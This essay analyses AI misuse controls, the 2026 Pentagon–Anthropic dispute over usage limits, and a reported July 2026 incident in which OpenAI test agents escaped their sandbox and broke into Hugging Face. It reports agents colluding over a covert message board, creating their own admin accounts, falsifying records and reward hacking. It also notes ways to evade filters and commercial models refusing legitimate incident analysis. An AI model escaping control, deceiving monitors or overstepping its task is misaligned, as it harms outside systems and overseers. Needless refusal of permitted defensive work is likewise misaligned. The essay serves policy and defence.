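| Source | Identity check | Misuse filter | Other obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous user | Little or none | Reads request and answer | Refusal training, account closure |
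| Verified user | Before access | Looser, or off for that subject | Stored records, loss of access |
| Employee | At hiring and login | Only if the company applies it to staff | Internal permissions, monitoring |
| Agent inside the developer | None on the agent's intentions | Only if the company applies it to internal traffic | Permissions, isolation, monitoring |

Anonymous users face the strongest filter. When it catches a harmful request, a weaker model answers instead, and that model may also refuse. If the filter misses one, investigators may later use the stored conversation to trace the request to an account, though not necessarily to a real person.

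If a verified user, such as a security engineer at a Glasswing company, sends the request to Mythos 5, the model may well comply, since the programme exists to find and demonstrate flaws. The company knows who the engineer is, so it can cut off access or help the police afterwards. That deters many people but does not physically prevent an attack. Government users can have separate terms, and the Pentagon and Anthropic have fought in court over the Pentagon's.

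Customer controls are less effective against the employee, because the company already trusts that person. Researchers who measure a model's hacking ability need a version without filters. A sensible company would limit that version to the few people who need it for their work, record what they do, and require a colleague's approval for the riskiest tests. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction. CyberScoop quotes Amodei as saying that the company had delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

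An agent can do something dangerous that nobody asked it to do. For example, an engineer might tell an agent to fix a failing program, and the agent might decide that a file on another server would help and look for a way into that server. Checking the engineer's identity would not prevent this. CyberScoop reports that over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal testing environments, in some cases hacking real systems to pursue an objective.

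A misuse filter could still help here because it reads the model's output as well as the request. If the developer ran its internal agents' work through the same filter, the filter might detect break-in code whether a person or the model initiated the attack. This is the clearest way Anthropic's misuse controls could also help guard against loss of control. However, the published tests measured how well the filter resisted people and programs trying to trick it from outside. A capable agent trying to avoid detection might split the attack across several harmless-looking files, or find a server the filter didn't cover.

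Microsoft proposes other controls for agents, giving each one its own identity, an accountable owner, and permissions limited to its task. Software outside the model would enforce those limits, and for high-risk systems an external brake could pause or shut down the agent. These controls would also restrict an employee who tried to misuse the agent, unless that employee could change its permissions.

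### What the release pause limits

The November pause keeps new models from the public, so it limits what outsiders can do with Anthropic's technology. But a model is as capable before its release as after, and the pause does not necessarily stop Anthropic from using unreleased models or training the next one. Better misuse filters would end the pause, but they would not make a model safer when staff use it without them.

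Amodei disclosed the pause alongside three other measures that affect different stages of development:

| Measure | What it delays | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Release pause | Public use of new frontier models | Until misuse filters improve |
| Limited internal deployment | Full internal use of one frontier model | While testing and strengthening controls |
| Training delay | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, to January |
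| Waiting period | Use of each new frontier model in research to improve future ones | 14 days |

The six-week training delay was separate from the release pause, although CyberScoop reports it as a delay to a release. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic delayed training mainly to protect model weights from theft and improve the quality of alignment, and no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

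The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect on capability. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the group's median estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, and says this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the company can keep improving its methods during the delay and begin the postponed training run with better ones. Amodei was describing a commercial sacrifice, which can be large even if dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time.

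The delay may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it well. For example, spending six weeks making its weights much harder to steal would reduce a serious risk, whether or not the next model arrives later.

The 14-day waiting period would slow progress more if the company kept to it for years. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they are not independent.

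### The gap between public and internal use

Withholding a model from the public could speed up research, because the chips that would have served customers become available for training and experiments. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose the opposite shift to slow AI down. Auditors would check that companies move computing power from capabilities research to work such as serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A release pause also costs the company revenue and would eventually leave it less money for chips, so it could either speed up or slow down research overall.

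The public and the government also learn less about a model that stays inside the company. Customers find faults that internal testers miss, as Amazon's researchers did within days of Fable 5's launch. Anthropic has tried to compensate by giving outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, roughly the same access to its models as employees have.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), by LessWrong contributor annawang, proposes a rule that would cover internal use directly. A developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of a new model's weights, then wait a fixed number of days before using the model for anything except safety testing. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. Training could continue during the wait, partly because stopping it would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing.

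In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei proposes legislation that would let the government block internal training and deployment, as well as commercial releases, if they present an unacceptable risk. Lifland's group supports this power but expects disputes over risk judgments, because the science of measuring such risks is immature. A release pause backed by such a law could limit capabilities, whereas Anthropic's voluntary pause leaves the decision about internal use to the company.

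### How much time defenders gain

Restricted release gives defenders time to prepare, even if it leaves the model's capabilities unchanged. Once Glasswing members had repaired a flaw and system owners had installed the repair, attackers could no longer use it, even if they later had a model as good as Mythos. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models did the equivalent of a year's testing for flaws in under three weeks.

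Organisations outside Project Glasswing can also benefit. A small hospital is unlikely to join, but it probably uses software from companies that have joined. It would still have to protect any old or specialised systems that no member maintains.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 publicly nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Defenders kept their advantage after the launch because the filters still blocked attackers from using the model's strongest hacking skills. The advantage lasts until attackers can get similar skills elsewhere. If the trend Epoch measured continued, typical frontier models would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026.

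Open-weight models are the larger problem because nobody can stop users from removing the filters. O'Brien and colleagues estimated in 2025 that open-weight models lag six to twelve months behind closed ones. At that lag, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and April 2027, or perhaps somewhat later because Mythos was so far ahead of the trend. Anthropic's filter against distillation is partly an attempt to lengthen the lag by making Claude's abilities harder to copy.

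Some of the advantage may have been small from the start. In Anthropic's tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as those in the Amazon report and wrote the same demonstration attack. The startup AISLE says that even some small open models recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to advertise Mythos Preview. But the flaws in the Amazon report were simple, and Mythos was furthest ahead at building reliable attacks, which is harder than recognising flaws.

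## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over usage limits

A usage policy controls misuse by contract. The customer promises not to use a model for certain purposes, and the supplier can stop doing business with a customer who breaks the promise. The policy can cover harms that no filter would detect, because it applies to the customer's whole project rather than to each request. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the US government now calls the Department of War, went to court after a dispute over two such promises. Anthropic wanted these promises from officials who were fully authorised to use its models.

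### Limits that existed only on paper

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has had its own versions, called Claude Gov. Under the terms described in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the military could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

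Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. Once it had delivered a model, it could not read the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the software could not block anything. If an official had broken the promise, the company would probably have found out only through a leak or from a contractor.

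Technical limits can block legitimate work as well as misuse. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Limiting use only by contract would have avoided that interruption, but would also have let a criminal's prompts through.

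The ban on autonomous warfare also limits the model's autonomy. If commanders obey it, a person stays involved in decisions to kill, which guards against a faulty or misaligned model as well as a reckless officer. But the ban binds only the commanders, so it would do nothing about an agent that exceeded its orders.

### From negotiation to blacklisting

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the clause. If he refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would either declare the company a supply-chain risk, treating it as a threat to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the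 restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. The designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might expose its systems to sabotage or spying.

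The government did not behave consistently afterwards. Under Secretary Emil Michael had written the memorandum that justified the designation and described Anthropic as a "hostile party". On 4 March he emailed Amodei about new contract language and said they were "very close". By April, according to news reports cited in the court's order, the National Security Agency was deploying Anthropic's Mythos model.

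### Each side's reasons

The government's main argument, made by Hegseth, was that military decisions did not belong to unelected technology executives. He accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that it had no interest in the uses Anthropic feared, which were mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, and weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, Anthropic's bans on these uses would barely restrict the Pentagon in practice, but they would give a supplier a say in what counted as a violation.

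Michael's memorandum added a security argument, that an AI model is a "black box" and the company that trains it could hide biases in it or alter its behaviour during a war. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael's distrust grew after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the government's position, arguing that a military cannot plan around a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

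Anthropic regarded the bans as safeguards. It said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, it said existing law "was not written to address" what AI makes possible, so a lawful programme could still be dangerous.

A rough calculation illustrates the second concern. Suppose 50 million people each send 20 messages a day and a reader needs five seconds per message. Reading them all would take about 174,000 people working eight-hour days, and any of them might object or talk to a journalist. An AI system could do the same work with a small staff. As models improve, the reliability argument against autonomous weapons should weaken, while the argument against mass surveillance should get stronger.

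### Two courts, two answers

Because the government had used two laws, Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement statute for national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
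| Is hostile intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access a model after delivering it. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticized it publicly. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for that criticism and had denied the company a fair process.

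The appeals court's majority was more concerned with Anthropic's next model than its current one. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". They also rejected the claim of retaliation. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), they pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing government work. The Pentagon had included the company in a $200 million contract in July 2025, and acted against it only when it refused the new clause.

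Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering subversion and deception, but not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and becoming a national security threat.

The majority's interpretation could discourage technical safeguards as well as contractual ones. A supplier that trains its next model to refuse certain orders changes what the product can do, even if it announces and explains the change. The Pentagon already tests new Claude models before using them, and Lin noted that the government had not explained why this was insufficient. Testing would easily catch an announced refusal but might miss a well-hidden backdoor, especially if the model could detect that it was being tested, so the majority's worry about suppliers has some basis.

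On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law stands. The government was expected to appeal the California ruling (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

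Even if Anthropic won both cases, the two bans would not return. Lin wrote that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that many others had never raised such concerns. A limit in one company's contracts binds a government only while the government wants that company's product more than it dislikes the terms.

### Misuse by people in charge

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the word "misuse" covers two threats that need different defences. One is that AI will give weak actors, such as terrorists, the means to do enormous damage in areas where AI helps attackers more than defenders. The other is that AI will give people who are already powerful an advantage nobody can challenge. For example, a head of government might use AI to stage a coup from within, or the head of an AI company might use it to seize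 power.

Refusals and data filtering help against terrorists. Shlegeris thinks they do little against the head of an AI company, who can order staff to remove them, or against a government that takes over the system. Protecting models from theft doesn't solve this either, because neither of them needs to steal the model. Shlegeris also accuses AI developers of blurring the distinction between these threats, so that their work against terrorism seems to deal with misuse in general.

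One reply is that refusal training still hinders a powerful person. A plotter whose standard model reliably refuses to help plan a coup needs a version trained to follow every instruction, and a company can require several people to approve access to that version. If the standard model were easy to trick, the plotter could use it without approval, and the company would have to restrict everyone's everyday work to get the same protection.

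This reply is convincing for obvious crimes inside a company. It is weaker for surveillance, as the person who made it conceded, because much of the work looks routine. A request to summarise where someone travelled last year and whom they met could concern a foreign spy or an opposition politician, and the model may be unable to distinguish the two. The reply also depends on somebody being able to refuse to hand over the unrestricted version of the model. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act showed how a government might try to overrule a supplier that refused.

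### Does restricting access concentrate power?

Keeping a dangerous ability from the public leaves it with the people who control access. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes a similar conflict in surveillance. Governments may need to watch for people building weapons with AI, but they could later use the same surveillance against their opponents. Martin rates permanent totalitarian rule as unlikely but potentially very severe, though these ratings rest on intuition rather than rigorous evidence.

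The danger that restricting an AI ability will give officials a political advantage depends on the ability. Refusing to help the public design pathogens gives them hardly any, since an opposition party has no use for a pathogen. Restricting hacking could give them more. If only an intelligence agency and a few large companies had a model that could find unknown flaws in phones, the agency could break into an opposition leader's phone, and the leader's security staff would have no comparable model to find the flaw first. Sharing the fixes, as members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing do, protects the leader without giving everyone the model, unless the agency keeps some flaws to itself.

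The length of the restriction also matters. A head start of a few weeks leaves little time to gain lasting control, but a company that kept a much better model to itself for two years would have far more opportunity to do so, particularly if the model could do the work of thousands of researchers or analysts.

Releasing everything to everyone would reduce this danger but also help criminals. A better compromise is to give access to more kinds of trusted users, including some who don't answer to the government or the developer, such as universities, newspapers and the security staff of opposition parties. The developer or the government would still choose them, so published criteria and a right of appeal would be important.

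### Transparency and divided authority

Shlegeris suggests transparency as a defence because a small group will find it harder to seize power if many people know what AI systems it has. A developer could tell an independent body which of its models lack refusals and who can use them. In the military, an inspector general could read the risk scores that Claude Gov already records but that Anthropic cannot see.

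But disclosure can easily become a formality. The law behind the designation that Lin set aside requires the Secretary to notify committees of Congress and to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Hegseth notified the committees, but his letters did not describe what other measures the Pentagon had considered. Publicity also does not stop an official who is willing to act openly. Anthropic's two bans were public, and the Pentagon still rejected them.

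Divided authority goes further by requiring a second person or institution to agree. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed a version of this in December 2025, under which the Pentagon would have to phone Anthropic for an exception to one of its bans. This would work poorly during a missile attack, when officers may have only minutes, but much better for a surveillance programme, which officials plan over months.

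A private company is also an awkward choice for the second authority, because voters cannot remove its executives and it wants the government's business. A court would be better. Congress could, for example, require a warrant before an agency uses AI to combine Americans' location, financial and communications records. The law would apply to any company's model, so the Pentagon could not avoid it by changing suppliers.

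The model's own refusals could be a further check, much like a soldier's refusal to carry out an illegal order. But a model could be wrong to disobey its legitimate operators, and they need to be able to correct it. Developers can reduce this conflict by training a model to refuse to help with flagrant crimes but never to resist shutdown or retraining. The protection then depends on who has the authority to retrain the model and whether anyone else has to agree.

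## The OpenAI–Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. No criminal or official had asked them to. OpenAI had safeguards that might have stopped the agents, but it had built them mainly for its customers and left many off during the test. Similar safeguards on commercial models then hindered Hugging Face's investigation.

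### Safeguards on and off during the test

The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. A misuse filter would spoil the measurement, because a skilled model that refuses every hacking task gets the same score as an unskilled one. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that it had reduced the models' refusals and left out the filters that its products use to block dangerous hacking requests.

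Other safeguards were missing, some less related to the measurement. The fullest summary is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August with a longer technical report.

| Safeguard | State during the test |
|---|---|
| Filter on hacking requests | Off, to measure the models' full ability |
| Refusals of hacking requests | Reduced, for the same reason |
| Product instructions to stay within bounds | Absent |
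| Second model that reviews risky actions | Absent |
| Monitor that reads agents' written reasoning | Covered most internal coding agents, but not this test |
| Isolation from the internet | On, but the agents got around it |
| Ordinary security alarms | On, but staff let the test continue after an alarm in June |

OpenAI could have turned off the filter, which changes a model's score by stopping it from answering, and kept the monitor, which can watch for activity outside the test without changing the score. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour.

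GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the intrusion, but a research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible. Rules about which customers may use a model would not have restrained the research model.

### Warnings from May to July

In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents accessing the internet without permission and exchanging messages with each other. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw agents using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue.

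On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, responders found that the agents had also gained administrator control of it. The company took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses it knew about. It resumed hacking tests two days later. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders in charge of the outage response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

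The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

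Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats the events of May and June as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The alarm in June worked and the right people saw it, so better detection alone would not have been enough. One plausible explanation is that hacking looks normal during a hacking test. Any security team would be alarmed if an accountant's computer started searching the company network for weaknesses, but the same behaviour from an ExploitGym agent might seem like part of the test.

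Companies can reduce this ambiguity by deciding in advance what agent behaviour is unacceptable. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the cybersecurity advisory firm IANS, recommends clear thresholds for unauthorised access, use of credentials and attempts to bypass controls. Once an agent crosses a threshold, staff should isolate it and investigate before restoring its access.

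### Whether production safeguards would have caught it

After the intrusion, OpenAI ran its production safeguards on records of the agents' actions and concluded that the safeguards would have flagged the activity. The evidence for this is stronger for some safeguards than for others.

The filter on hacking requests would have flagged the models' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. This result is the least informative because the filter would have flagged the assigned test as well as the intrusion.

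Product instructions seem to strongly affect how models behave. In preliminary experiments, models running with the software and instructions of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, were less than 1% as likely to attack systems outside the test as they were in a plainer research setup. But a developer may run a great many agents. If 5% of 10,000 agents would attack an outside system, a hundredfold reduction would lower the number from 500 to 5, and five agents that share what they find can still do serious damage.

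Codex also has an "auto-review" mode, in which another model checks actions that need special permission before the agent takes them. It can block a risky action or ask the user to confirm it. In each record OpenAI tested it on, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Auto-review is closer to an autonomy limit than a misuse filter is, because it checks what the agent is about to do, whatever the user asked for.

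The monitoring result is the most encouraging. OpenAI says its current system for reading agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company improved its detection of this sort of behaviour using what it learned from the investigation, so the system might do worse on an unfamiliar incident. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, which they did not do in June.

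The agents also made monitoring easy by writing openly about what they were doing. Outside researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and from Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour, but did not check OpenAI's claims about its safeguards. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that at least 20% of the agents studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions. About 7% of the records evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small-scale. The agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer and did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning. More capable agents that were trying to fool their human overseers would be much harder to monitor.

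### Filters that blocked the investigators

Hugging Face had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff first gave the log to leading commercial models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' safety filters blocked these requests because the log was full of real attack commands. A filter that checks only the text of a request cannot distinguish someone trying to understand an attack from someone trying to repeat it.

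The models that refused were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis then took hours instead of days. Because the model ran in-house, Hugging Face also didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the log to another company.

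The filters thus hindered people trying to contain rogue agents that were themselves running without such filters. Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advises companies to choose and vet, before an emergency, a capable model that they can run themselves.

That advice conflicts with other efforts to limit AI. A ban on capable open-weight models would have removed Hugging Face's fallback, and American chip controls are partly meant to slow the Chinese companies that make some of the best open-weight models. But open models also help attackers. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) cites the security firm ThreatDown, which found more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers advertised them as free of guardrails, with 22 million downloads in 30 days. ThreatDown sells security software, so it has a reason to emphasise the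 danger.

Tiered access could resolve much of the conflict. OpenAI had added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme by 21 July, but by then Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and begun its analysis with GLM-5.2. OpenAI's approval also did not apply to the models that Forlini names, which belong to a competitor. To be ready, a company needs approval from each supplier in advance, or one check that several suppliers accept.

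Diana Kelley, the chief information security officer of Noma Security, told SecureWorld that no leading provider offered a verified way for incident responders to get around the filters. OpenAI did have a programme, but a company under attack cannot wait for someone to review its application. A provider could approve hospitals, banks and platforms such as Hugging Face ahead of time, then give their responders a version of its model that explains attack logs but refuses to write new attacks. If an intruder stole a responder's password, this version would be less useful to them than an unfiltered model.

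### Permissions for agents

Suppose an agent fixes bugs in a company's billing software. The company could give the agent its own account, with a named engineer responsible for it. Through that account, the agent could open the billing code and some fake customer records, but not the real customer database or the internet. Its credential, the digital key that proves its identity to other software, could expire after two hours. The engineer on duty could suspend the agent at any time, even halfway through a repair.

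Giving each agent its own identity makes it possible to tell which agent did what. If 500 agents share one key, the records show only that someone used it, and cancelling it stops all 500. OpenAI had given many of its research agents a shared credential for installing software packages through an internal service. The agents found that they could also use it to leave one another messages, without exploiting any flaw. A credential that only allowed downloads would have closed this channel, though the agents later found others.

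OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work in early July. Cancelling a credential stops an agent only if it has no other way in. On 20 July, responders had to delete 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created for themselves. An agent that can create accounts or change permissions can undo the limits on its own work, so those powers need the tightest control.

People also need clear authority to stop an agent. OpenAI's staff had the chance to stop one in June but decided there was no need. Under the company's new rules for the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so uncertainty now leads to a pause. OpenAI is also clarifying who may approve a restart, and eventually wants software to shut down the worst cases without waiting for a person.

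The time limits still give software a long time to act. Maundrill (2026) reports in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* that the monitoring system should send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. Responders then have another 30 minutes, so an hour could pass before they stop it. Jeff Brown of IANS points out that the agents in July needed nearly 13 hours to go from controlling one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines. Stopping them within an hour would have been soon enough then, but might not be for faster agents.

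OpenAI concluded from the intrusion that a company should never assume any single control is fully secure. It now puts several independent barriers around its riskiest work and uses its own models to look for gaps in them.

### Treating models as insiders

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), proposes that companies treat AI models like powerful employees. Businesses already guard against "insider risk", the danger that someone with legitimate access will steal, make a serious mistake or be hacked. Nadella argues that the same precautions suit AI models, which can be dangerous without being malicious.

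The main idea is to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it." A bank might rent a model from OpenAI, but the bank would decide which accounts the model can open, and software outside the model would enforce that decision. The bank would keep tamper-proof records that a person can read, and an authorised person could always pause the model mid-task.

The July intrusion supports the case for keeping controls where a model can't access them. Axios reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An agent that can disable monitoring is much harder to stop, whether a person directed it or it acted on its own.

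Comparing models to employees also has limits. A dishonest employee usually acts alone or with a few others, and most people fear prison. But Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Companies often require a second employee to approve a large payment because two employees are less likely to both be dishonest than one is to be dishonest alone. This rule offers much less protection if the second approver is another copy of the same model, with the same training and weaknesses.

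Nadella partly addresses this by saying that a model's work should not be checked only by that model. He also warns that using one model to watch another can create "nested black boxes" that nobody fully understands. OpenAI's auto-review and reasoning monitors both use AI in this way. They are probably still worth having, since no human team could read tens of thousands of messages as agents wrote them. But they work best alongside fixed permissions that do not depend on a model's judgment. Microsoft sells security software and access to many companies' models, so it would profit if customers followed Nadella's advice.

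Microsoft has also tried to limit its models' behaviour with a 37-page draft code of conduct, published in September. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) says the code should guide the development of Microsoft's models from 2027. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the draft bans certain actions and that Microsoft has asked for feedback on it. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026).

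The rule about failing is highly relevant to July's events. Before the intrusion, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. According to OpenAI, those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents kept looking for a way to pass when they should have given up. OpenAI is now training its models to report broken tasks and stop safely.

Microsoft's code might have led an agent to report that its task was impossible. If it had not, only the permissions could have kept the agent out of other companies' systems.

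### Protecting the weights

A stolen model, like an open-weight one, runs without its developer's filters or monitors. Companies protect model weights mainly to keep criminals, competitors and foreign governments from stealing them. The same protection can also stop an employee from taking a copy without approval, or a model from copying itself to a computer that the developer doesn't control.

A developer can encrypt the stored weights and give only a few people the keys, require two people to approve any transfer, and limit how fast data leaves the building. Copying out a 750-gigabyte model would take about two hours at 100 megabytes per second but almost nine days at one megabyte per second, which gives security staff time to notice.

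After the intrusion, OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company thought it had locked down the weights of the whole model family by 23 July, but on 29 July it shut down another saved version that it had since identified. A developer cannot protect or switch off a copy that it has lost track of, so it needs an accurate list of every version and where each one is stored.

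In SecureWorld, Crystal Morin of the security firm Sysdig advises companies to back up model weights as rigorously as their most important databases. Backups help if an attacker deletes the originals, but each one is another copy to guard.

Weight security becomes more valuable as models improve, because a stolen copy can do more damage. It may also become harder to maintain, since a more capable model is better at finding gaps in it. Encryption protects stored weights, but most systems must decrypt them to run the model, so an agent that gained control of the machines running it might be able to reach the unencrypted weights.

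### A security failure or an alignment failure

Many security professionals saw the intrusion as a failure of basic precautions. Jake Williams of IANS called it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI did not add monitoring after learning that its agents were targeting an internal service. His colleague Jessica Hebenstreit thought OpenAI's report made the company look worse because it revealed so many missing controls. The agents also exploited a publicly known flaw on an OpenAI machine on 19 July, and fixing known flaws is routine security work.

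Many AI safety researchers were more worried that the agents had tried to break in at all. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, yet over 90% of those active on the message board at its height quickly joined in. OpenAI's investigation suggests that training contributed. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which would have made similar cheating more likely.

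Some agents refused to take part, but others were easily persuaded. OpenAI describes one that paused because it thought the next step was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent told it to. On the alignment view, this is the central problem, because a more capable agent with the same tendencies would find ways through better defences and might learn to hide its reasoning.

Either stronger isolation or better-behaved agents could have prevented the intrusion. If the isolation had held, the agents' willingness to cheat would have been an interesting test result. Weak isolation would have harmed nobody outside OpenAI if the agents had stayed within their task. The two camps disagree more about how to allocate additional money and researchers.

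In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) take a middle position. They are known for arguing that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did, and that ordinary institutions can manage most of its risks. They agree with the security professionals that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the intrusion. But they also agree with the safety researchers that preventing further incidents is urgent and requires new policy as well as better technology.

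They expect extra spending on control, meaning security for AI agents, to achieve more than extra spending on alignment. Companies had neglected existing control methods, which left easy improvements to make. They also don't think an agent acting on its own is automatically a catastrophe. They would rather identify the specific harms it could do, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, and build defences against each. Repairing software and guarding laboratories are therefore part of the response to loss of control.

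They concede that security for AI agents is not a solved problem. Ordinary security methods may have been enough for July's agents, but more capable ones will require new research. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, which weakens any plan that relies on companies to adopt good controls voluntarily. They propose making companies legally liable for what their agents do and setting standards for how AI developers run themselves.

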